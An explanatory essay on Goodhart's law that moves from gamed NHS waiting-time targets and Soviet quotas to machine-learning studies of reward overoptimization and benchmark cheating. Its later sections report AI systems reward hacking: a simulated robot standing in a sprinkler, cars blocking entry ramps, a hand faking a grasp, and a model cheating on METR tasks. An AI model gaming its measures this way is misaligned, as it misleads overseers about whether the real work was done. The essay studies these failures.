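Long waits had been a problem in Britain's National Health Service for 40 years. From 2001 the Department of Health gave each English trust (a body that runs hospitals, ambulances or other local services) a published star rating. The rating was based on about 50 kinds of target, but a few "key targets" mattered most. Managers whose trusts did badly faced public shaming and a higher risk of losing their jobs. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, called this system "targets and terror" and examined what happened under it up to 2004.

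The reported figures improved greatly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an accident and emergency department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance trusts had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, yet some managed only 40% in 1999–2000. After this became a key target for the star ratings, even the worst trust reached nearly 70%. As in Chicago, people had been collecting these figures for years, and their behaviour changed when the figures began to have consequences.

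Some ambulance response times were false. In a third of trusts, inspectors found evidence that someone had "corrected" times to bring them under eight minutes. If nobody tampers with the times, the number of responses should tail off fairly smoothly from one minute to the next, but the records Bevan and Hood use to illustrate the problem have a spike at eight minutes.

The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also varied, from fewer than 10% to more than 50%. A trust that reached 60 out of 100 such calls in time could meet the 75% target by reclassifying 20 of the slow ones as less urgent, since it would then have reached 60 out of 80. The range alone doesn't show that any trust did this on purpose.

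Doctors reported that hospitals drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period when emergency waits were being measured. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours, so those ambulances could not answer other calls. Another target required emergency patients to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours, and hospitals put trolleys in hallways and called them beds to meet it.

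The worst case was at a major hospital, which met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. According to incident forms filled in by staff, 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher. New patients did get seen sooner, so an auditor who checked the waiting list would have found it accurate.

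### How much of the improvement was real

Patient surveys provide a second source for the emergency waits. The share of patients who said they had been seen within four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% in 2004–05, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but if their memories were equally bad in both years, the 8-point rise suggests that some of the improvement was real.

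Whether the official figures exaggerated the improvement depends on their starting point, which is unclear. The National Audit Office's figures imply that 77% of patients left within four hours in 2002, which would make the official rise 19 points, more than twice what patients reported. But 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially reached 90% in 2002–03. If 90% is the right starting point, the official rise was smaller than the one patients reported. The difference may be related to the extra staff during the weeks that counted.

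Scotland can be compared with England on planned operations because it has a similar health service but didn't adopt the star ratings. According to the records, virtually nobody in England was waiting more than 12 months for admission at the end of March 2003, compared with 10% of patients on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. But one year's figures can't show what effect the targets had, because England might have had shorter waits anyway.

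Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, therefore compared the changes in the two countries:

effect = (England after − England before) − (Scotland after − Scotland before)

For example, if the share of long waits fell from 5% to 1% in England and rose from 6% to 8% in Scotland (again, invented numbers), the estimated effect would be −6 percentage points. This assumes that without the targets, the share in England would have changed by as much as it did in Scotland. If England had also hired more surgeons than Scotland in those years, the estimate would wrongly include the effect of the extra surgeons.

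Propper and colleagues measured the shares of people waiting more than 6, 9 and 12 months. Their estimates differed between published and unpublished data, but both showed waits falling in England relative to Scotland. Propper, Sutton and colleagues later suggested in *Incentives and targets in hospital care* (2010) that targets may work when most people agree that performance needs to improve. Waiting times seem to meet this condition, since few doctors or patients would have defended a wait of 18 months. That was the maximum in 2000, according to *You Don't Always Get What You Want*, an article from the health economics institute OHE. The maximum fell in steps to 6 months in 2005 and 18 weeks in 2008.

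Falsification probably can't account for all of the reduction in waiting lists. The National Audit Office found that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. A later check of 41 trusts found reporting errors at 19, but evidence of deliberate misreporting at only three, or 7%. If those 41 were a random sample, the share of all trusts that deliberately misreported could be from about 2% to 20%. Even at 20%, most trusts would have shortened their lists honestly, unless the inspectors missed a lot of misreporting.

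An LSE account of Bevan's research quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins, who had "no doubt" that targets and terror worked by focusing managers' effort on waiting times. That is compatible with what happened at the eye clinic. Managers who focus on one thing have less time for others, and a study of waiting times can't detect what they neglected.

### Four explanations for a good figure

Bevan and Hood list four things that might have happened when a trust reports that it has met its targets:

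1. Care is good everywhere, including where nobody measures it.
2. Measured care is good, but unmeasured care has become unacceptably bad.
3. The figures are accurate, but staff met the target in a way that defeats its purpose.
4. The trust missed the target and hid the fact.

During the 2005 election campaign, a voter complained to Tony Blair about the target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours. Because of the target, patients in many places could not book further ahead than that. Someone who wanted to see the doctor the following Thursday was worse off, even though every appointment met the target.

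Each kind of evidence rules out only some of these explanations. Surveys and retests can expose false figures, but can't show what happened to care or teaching they don't cover. Incident forms can reveal harm elsewhere, but only if someone thinks to collect them. There was no systematic audit of the English figures, and most evidence of gaming came from scattered inquiries. In the studies Bevan and Hood cite, between 7% and 33% of organisations had gamed the targets, but those studies covered different targets and kinds of trust, so the range isn't an estimate for the whole service.

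It is even harder to tell deliberate gaming from unintentional neglect. The eye clinic's managers may have known what the cancelled appointments would do to patients, or they may have thought only about the people waiting for a first appointment. The waiting list would look the same in either case. Bevan and Hood count any reduction in performance outside the targets as gaming, which avoids the question of motive.

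Hospital star ratings can also miss failures that nobody is trying to hide. In the 1990s, a hospital in Bristol had very high death rates in children's heart surgery, and the official inquiry said that this was not a story of bad people. Star ratings did not exist then, but they would not have recorded the problem. A study of adult intensive care found no relationship between a hospital's stars and its clinical quality.

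There is anecdotal evidence that publishing death rates makes surgeons reluctant to operate on high-risk patients, who may have the most to gain. Surgeons have some reason to worry. If a surgeon does 100 operations a year and each patient has a 2% chance of dying, he will have at least four deaths, twice the expected number, in about one year in seven. Adjusting for how ill the patients were doesn't remove this chance variation.

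### Counting papers and citations

Universities want to appoint people who advance knowledge, but a hiring committee may not be able to judge work outside its own specialities, so it counts papers and citations. In 2005 the physicist J. E. Hirsch proposed a single number for this purpose, the h-index, which is the largest number *h* for which a scientist has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, argues that Hirsch chose it largely because the data were already available. Anyone could find a scientist's h-index by sorting their papers by citations in a database.

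The h-index gives odd results even when nobody is trying to raise it. A scientist with three papers that have 1,000 citations each gets 3, while one with twenty papers that have 20 citations each gets 20. Authors can also raise it easily by splitting their papers. Eight papers with 12 citations each give an index of 8. If the author had split each paper in two, and everyone who cited the original cited both halves, she would have sixteen papers with 12 citations each and an index of 12.

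Manheim is more concerned about the work that the index discourages. Researchers may rely heavily on a dataset or software, but they cite it less than its importance deserves. A researcher who needs publications in leading journals to get a permanent post may do better to keep their data private and write more papers from it than to share it.

These are reasonable predictions about what the incentives would do, but Manheim doesn't measure how often scientists respond this way. His evidence on research is weaker than Jacob and Levitt's on schools, because they could give a class another test and there is no equivalent for finding out whether a paper advanced knowledge. If scientists publish more papers than they used to, they could be splitting their work, collaborating more, or working faster because of computers.

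### Soviet factories and the cobra bounty

Writers on targets often mention the Soviet factory that made useless nails to meet its quota, or the cobra bounty in colonial India. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the cobra story as possibly untrue, and people usually tell the nail story without naming the factory or the year, so it is safer to use both as illustrations than as evidence.

The general problem in Soviet industry is much better documented. Bevan and Hood, drawing on the economists Alec Nove and Joseph Berliner, describe three patterns:

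- **Ratchet effects.** Planners based next year's target on this year's output, so managers avoided doing too well. As Nove put it, "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".
- **Threshold effects.** A target pushes weak performers up to the required level, but gives strong ones a reason to fall back to it.
- **Output distortions.** Factories met their quotas at the expense of anything the quota left out, especially quality. Observers complained of this from Stalin's time to Gorbachev's.

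A common target lets the best performers relax, but a target based on each manager's own past results gives him a reason to hold back, so it is hard to avoid both problems. English ambulance trusts had a common target of 75% for responses within eight minutes, and they tended not to go much beyond it once they reached it. There were also strong allegations that some had moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people in eight minutes, which would have left people in villages waiting longer.

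Bevan and Hood credit Soviet targets with helping to industrialise a backward economy in the 1930s and rebuild it after the war, successes that the nail story leaves out. They also note that the neglect of quality became a chronic problem.

### Targets for the outcome itself

Dan Davies thinks that the popular wording of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being good once it becomes a target, "can't be right". In his newsletter post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, he gives the example of a vaccination programme with a target for reducing smallpox, where the number of smallpox cases is still a good measure of the number of smallpox cases. He also points out that Goodhart himself advised on New Zealand's 1989 central bank law, which began modern inflation targeting, so Goodhart can hardly have opposed all targets.

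Davies prefers Goodhart's original version of the law, which is about statistical regularities. He thinks it applies when people target something that merely tends to accompany what they want. If they target the outcome itself but measure it inaccurately, he considers that a different problem. He would rather call teaching to the test "not testing the right thing".

One of Davies's readers objected that a health service can only count the smallpox cases that somebody detects and reports. It could cut the number by testing fewer people, or by threatening doctors who report cases. The English ambulance figures support this. Patients care directly about how fast an ambulance arrives, so response time is close to the kind of outcome Davies has in mind, but a third of trusts still appear to have altered the recorded times.

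Davies could reply that this was false reporting and not Goodhart's law. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government can reduce false reporting by having someone other than the people being judged collect the data, just as a central bank with an inflation target shouldn't compile the inflation statistics. In Chicago, teachers or administrators "cleaned" the answer sheets before sending them off, erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones, which gave them an easy opportunity to cheat. Jacob and Levitt think proper safeguards could greatly reduce that kind of cheating at relatively low cost. Such measures would not have helped at the eye clinic, where the figures were right.

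Davies's own remedy, taken from the management theorist Stafford Beer, is for the person in charge to specify the outputs he wants and the resources available, then let the staff decide how to do the work. Davies admits that hardly anyone has staff they can trust completely. Another reader added that nobody can test everything we want education to achieve, so nobody can tell schools exactly what output to produce.

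### Making a measure harder to game

Manheim recommends several ways to design measures when people may try to exploit them. The four below make it harder for people to know what to aim for, or reduce what they gain by aiming for any one thing.

| Method | How it hinders gaming | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Diversification: use several measures | Raising one brings only part of the reward | People find it harder to know what to work on, and designers have to check more measures for loopholes |
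| Secrecy: don't say what the measure is | People can't aim at it directly | People trust the system less, and they work out the measure once rewards arrive |
| Randomisation: let chance decide which measures count, or how much | Effort spent on gaming one measure may earn nothing | The weights no longer match what matters, and people may think the result unfair |
| Specification after the fact: choose the measure or weights once people have acted | Designers can ignore a measure that people gamed | Feedback comes late, and whoever chooses can favour friends |

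Manheim argues for these methods from examples and doesn't test them. The studies of Chicago and England provide some indirect evidence.

Using several tests did little to stop cheating in Chicago. Pupils took four tests, and a class that cheated on exactly one of any three was about ten times as likely to cheat on the fourth as a class that cheated on none of the three. Manheim warns that extra tests don't help if people can cheat on all of them in the same way. He makes a better case for using varied measures to stop schools neglecting other subjects. If reading and arithmetic each count for half of a school's score, art and science count for nothing. Adding even a crude count of hours spent on art would make a head teacher less likely to cancel it. But a long list of measures isn't enough, since England's 50 indicators still missed the quality of intensive care.

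Jacob and Levitt developed their method for catching cheating teachers using tests that pupils had already taken, so those teachers couldn't have planned to evade it. Now that the method is public, a careful cheat would know to change different questions for different pupils. In Jacob and Levitt's simulations, this cut the detection rate from nearly 60% to 34% when six answers were changed for half the class.

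For years Chicago also chose about 100 classes at random for a second test. If about 200 classes cheated each year, as Jacob and Levitt estimated, and these were 4% or 5% of the total, a random 100 would have included only four or five of them. Teachers also had little reason to fear punishment, with only one known case in a decade. The 2002 retest, which included 76 classes chosen because they looked suspicious, led to investigations of 29. Random checks are still useful for estimating how common cheating is, because classes chosen on suspicion don't represent the rest.

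Manheim also suggests setting a standard for people to reach instead of rewarding them for ever higher scores. This reduces the pressure, but it can lead to the threshold effects seen in the ambulance trusts. A limit can even become a target. Manheim reports that when regulators capped the hours airline crews could work, airlines tried to keep their crews as close to the cap as possible.

Manheim's simplest suggestion is to ask, before introducing a measure, how someone would cheat on it. A hospital that had asked which appointments the new target left out might have thought of follow-ups. He also suggests reviewing measures at fixed dates and dropping them if the distortion outweighs the benefit.

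Both he and Davies think numbers often work better as a reason to investigate than as a basis for rewards. A fall in a school's reading scores could prompt a visit instead of a penalty, and teachers would then have less reason to hide it. But it is hard to keep officials from using the same numbers to reward or penalize. Experts designed England's phonics check to find children in their first year of formal schooling who were at risk of struggling with reading. According to Manheim, officials soon began using it to grade teachers and schools.

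## Machine-learning experiments in which measure and aim are both scored

Researchers who train AI systems can compare the effects of more and less pressure on a measure. They raise a system's score on the measure a little at a time, save the system at each step, and score each saved version on a stand-in for the aim. Training doesn't use this second score, so the researchers can see where the two scores begin to diverge. Nobody could make a similar comparison for the English health service, which can't be run again with slightly less pressure on waiting times.

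### Overfitting

The simplest case is fitting a curve to data. People want good predictions about new cases, but fitting reduces the error on cases they already have. Suppose a spring stretches by exactly 1 cm per kilogram. Someone who doesn't know this hangs 1, 2, 3 and 4 kg on it and, measuring carelessly, reads 1.2, 1.7, 3.3 and 3.8 cm. The best straight line misses the readings by up to 0.33 cm and predicts 4.85 cm for 5 kg, close to the true 5. A cubic curve passes through all four readings but predicts 1.0 cm, because it fits the measurement errors as well as the spring's actual behaviour.

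Statisticians call this *overfitting*, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes it as a special case of Goodhart's law. The usual remedy is *early stopping*, in which researchers keep some data out of the training, check the system's error on it regularly, and stop when that error starts to rise, even if the error on the training data is still falling. This works well when the held-back cases resemble the ones people care about and have known answers, but a company that wants its chatbot to be helpful has no set of answers whose true helpfulness is known.

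### Reward models and the gold scorer

Training a chatbot can involve scoring far more answers than people could read. Companies therefore collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a second program, a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how far this training can go before the answers get worse.

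Paying people to judge enough answers would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues instead used a large reward model, which they called the "gold" scorer. It had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network.

1. The gold scorer compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always preferred the one to which it gave the higher score.
2. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict these preferences.
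3. They raised the score from a small model in steps, and recorded the gold score at each step.

They applied pressure in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one that the small reward model scores highest. In *reinforcement learning*, they adjust the language model itself so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. They measured the pressure by the KL divergence, which describes how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold score R closely followed these curves:

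Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Setting the slope of the first curve to zero shows that true quality peaks at d = α/2β, and it is back where it started at twice that distance. The second curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level about 2.7 times as far out. If α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 (invented values), best-of-n gives these results:

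| Answers to choose from | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The peak comes at about 147 answers, and choosing from 60,000 gives a worse answer on average than choosing from ten.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted the results up to 60,000, which is a harder test than fitting data they already had. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so quality fell more slowly. More comparisons also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance as a smaller model's.

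Gao and colleagues think the fall is mainly an extremal effect. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. It will then score very long answers above short ones, even when the question needs a short answer.

The models in that experiment are old, but later work has found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits results from methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. Correcting for length didn't remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

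In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the best-of-n experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold scorer and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the peak were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million would raise it by only 41%. For their smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

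### Stopping before the fall

Someone who could see the gold score would stop optimising at its peak. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether someone could stop in time without seeing the aim. They used small artificial worlds, such as a grid in which a program moves from square to square and collects rewards. In each world they drew a true reward at random, along with a series of measures that resembled it less and less, and optimised each measure with increasing pressure. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. That share depends on how they drew the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often this happens in practical tasks.

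The explanation is geometric. Suppose a walker wants to go north but follows a compass needle that points 60° east of north. He moves north as well as east until he reaches a fence he can't cross. He can still make progress in the needle's direction by walking along the fence. If the fence runs 20° south of east, every 100 metres along it takes him 64 metres further in the needle's direction and 34 metres south. In the experiments, the fences are the limits on what a program can do, and harder optimisation pushes it against more of them.

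Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule requires an upper limit, θ, on the angle between the measure and the aim. In the example, the walker should stop when each metre he walks gains less than sin θ metres in the needle's direction. If θ is 60°, sin θ is 0.87, so he should stop at this fence, where each metre gains him only 0.64 metres. Along a fence that ran 10° *north* of east, he would gain 0.94 metres and should continue.

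The rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. It loses reward because it guards against the worst case. If the walker knows only that his destination lies within 60° of the needle, it might be 30° south of east, and walking along the first fence would then take him almost straight towards it, but the rule would still stop him. The rule suits people who would rather lose a lot of possible benefit than risk making things worse, and it fails if they have set θ too low.

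### A measure that correlates with the aim

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) imagine someone who wants to use a few self-driving cars to get everyone on a road home sooner. That person might choose average speed as the measure, since in normal traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But a program they trained to maximise average speed used its cars to block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic already on the motorway moved freely, while drivers on the ramps waited indefinitely.

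Laidlaw and colleagues call a measure a *correlated proxy* if it correlates with the aim under some ordinary way of behaving, which they call the base policy. By their definition, a program is reward hacking if it optimises such a measure but achieves less of the aim than the base policy does. In the traffic example, the base policy is a standard model of human driving. The definition excludes measures that didn't correlate with the aim under the base policy, and disappointing results that are still no worse than the base policy's.

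It also suggests a remedy, which is to penalise the program for getting into situations that are rare under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

gain in aim ≥ (1/r) × [gain in measure − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Here r is the correlation between the measure and the aim under the base policy, and both gains are in standard deviations under that policy. χ² measures how differently the program and the base policy distribute their time among situations and actions. If r is 0.8, the measure has risen by 1 and χ² is 1, the aim must have risen by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement in the aim.

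The table gives the true reward in three simulations, where a higher number (closer to zero) is better. The fourth column adds the χ² penalty.

| Task | Base policy | Measure alone | Measure with penalty | Trained on the aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |

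In the traffic simulation, the true reward is the negative of total commuting time. Maximising speed alone made that time about 25 times as long, but with a penalty for departing from ordinary behaviour, maximising speed halved it. The penalty helped much less in the pandemic simulation, where the measure left out the political consequences of some decisions. Staying close to ordinary behaviour prevents disasters, but it also rules out policies much better than the ordinary one.

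Developers of language models usually penalise unusual *actions*, but this did not help the simulated diabetes patients. Giving slightly too little insulin is never an unusual action, but doing it repeatedly leads to blood sugar levels that the base policy would almost never produce, so penalising those levels worked.

These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the highest true reward. Someone who can't observe the aim would have to guess the strength or estimate r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) extends the approach by training against a set of measures that plausibly correlate with the aim.

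### Why the score in Breakout is safe

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. A program that learns to maximise its score becomes very good at the game. The score is a slightly crude measure of skill because bricks further back are worth more points, so a program will go for those first, even if a person would rather clear the screen quickly. This does little harm, and more training doesn't make it worse.

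Breakout is safe because the program can do almost nothing except move the paddle, and it earns points only by breaking bricks. It can't reach a very high score without keeping the ball in play. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a single number can rank the options perfectly for a particular task. In a small domain, people may be able to check whether it does.

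Even in a small environment, a program can sometimes raise its score without achieving the aim. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* mentions a racing game in which a program went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. One of Laidlaw and colleagues' simulations is a tiny grid, with fewer possibilities than Breakout, where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot can score well without watering anything by standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. Training on that score reduced the true reward from 5.86 to 2.35. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) adapted grids like this for language models and found that training raised the visible reward while hidden safety performance stayed the same or got worse.

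### AI judges in 2026

Many developers now train language models on open-ended questions by having another AI system judge the answers against a list of criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions. Every 20 steps, they tested it on questions from a different source, and both the training judge and a stronger judge scored its answers. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and had fallen to about 28% by step 600. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

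Yang and colleagues point out that if the stronger judge were just consistently harsher, its whole curve would be lower, but it wouldn't fall while the other curve rises. They accept that this doesn't rule out a judge whose mistakes change as the answers change.

The researchers then left out a random selection of the criteria at each step, so that the model couldn't rely on any one of them. Manheim had recommended this kind of randomisation for institutions but didn't test it. Leaving out about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% in science, and from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine. But the science model trained on all the criteria had reached 67.5% near step 200, so stopping there would have helped more. The stronger judge costs about 20 times as much to run, but a developer who can afford to use it every 20 steps can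 find that peak. Leaving out criteria seems most useful to developers who can't tell when to stop training.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found that training a story-writing model with a more accurate judge can produce a worse model. They trained judges to say which of two stories was better, then used each judge to train a model that writes stories. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first were more accurate on a fixed set of human stories than judges that gave only a verdict. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, a large gold judge rated the models trained by the verdict-only judges higher. In one comparison, the model trained by the reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501, while the one trained by the verdict-only judge reached 961.

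A judge's accuracy on existing stories is therefore also a measure, and choosing the most accurate judge can lead to worse writing. This resembles Cronbach and Meehl's point about coaching, since the writers learn to produce stories unlike any the researchers had used to test the judge. The experiment doesn't show that reasoning is the cause, because Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods. The gold judge was also a verdict-only model, so it may share some mistakes with the judges that did well. A limited check with a different judge was inconclusive.

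### The gold scorer is also a measure

Raychev and colleagues trained their gold judge on votes from Reddit, a discussion site, and its choices matched the votes on 79% of the story pairs held back from training. Votes are a rough guide to a story's quality, and nobody checked the judge against people's opinions of the stories that the trained models wrote.

In one example, Gao and colleagues asked a language model, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the small reward model picked the correct one, "A sponge". With 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, and the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. With 30,000, it picked one that described a pothole as "a structural vulnerability that allows water to penetrate its cavity". The gold scorer gave this answer 0.55, the last and highest point on the gold curve for this question, although most people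 would think it a worse answer than "A sponge".

Gao and colleagues say that their experiment leaves out any difference between the gold scorer's preferences and what people want. People's judgements can also be wrong. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball. Laidlaw and colleagues had the same difficulty with language models, and left out the comparison with a model trained on the "true" reward because they found that, with enough optimization pressure, a model could exploit that reward too.

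A falling gold score is still good evidence that something has gone wrong with the measure, especially if the gold scorer is much more capable, but a rising one is weaker evidence that the measure is working. If both scorers give higher scores to longer answers, for instance, both scores will keep rising as the answers become too long, and the actual quality of the answers will peak before the gold score does.

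### Measuring AI progress

Developers and governments judge AI systems by benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems whose answers are marked automatically. In 2026 OpenAI audited two of the best-known programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. In SWE-bench Verified, a system must fix real faults in software, and tests check whether the repair works. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* report that OpenAI examined 138 of this benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82, had tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

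These flaws distort the score in opposite directions. A system could fix every bug correctly and still fail dozens of the tests, or it could pass them by remembering the expected fixes. Near the top of the scale, a higher score might therefore come from better memory instead of better programming.

Cheating can make an even larger difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. In June 2026 it estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if attempts in which the model cheated counted as failures, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. The higher estimate is about 24 times the lower, though METR had warned in May that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. People might reasonably prefer different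 estimates depending on whether they want to know what the model *can* do or whether to trust it with a week's work.

Businesses mostly want software that people use. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads. At the 180% figure, coding activity per release more than doubled.

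The extra code may still have been useful. Perhaps people still have to review and test it by hand, which would delay releases, and new software may take time to find users. Developers may also be competing for a fixed number of users, so better programs would replace older ones without raising total downloads. But a manager who judged the tools by the amount of code written would have greatly overestimated how much more software reached users. Downloads are a better measure, though they would also miss the value of a program that helps many patients but is used by only one hospital.
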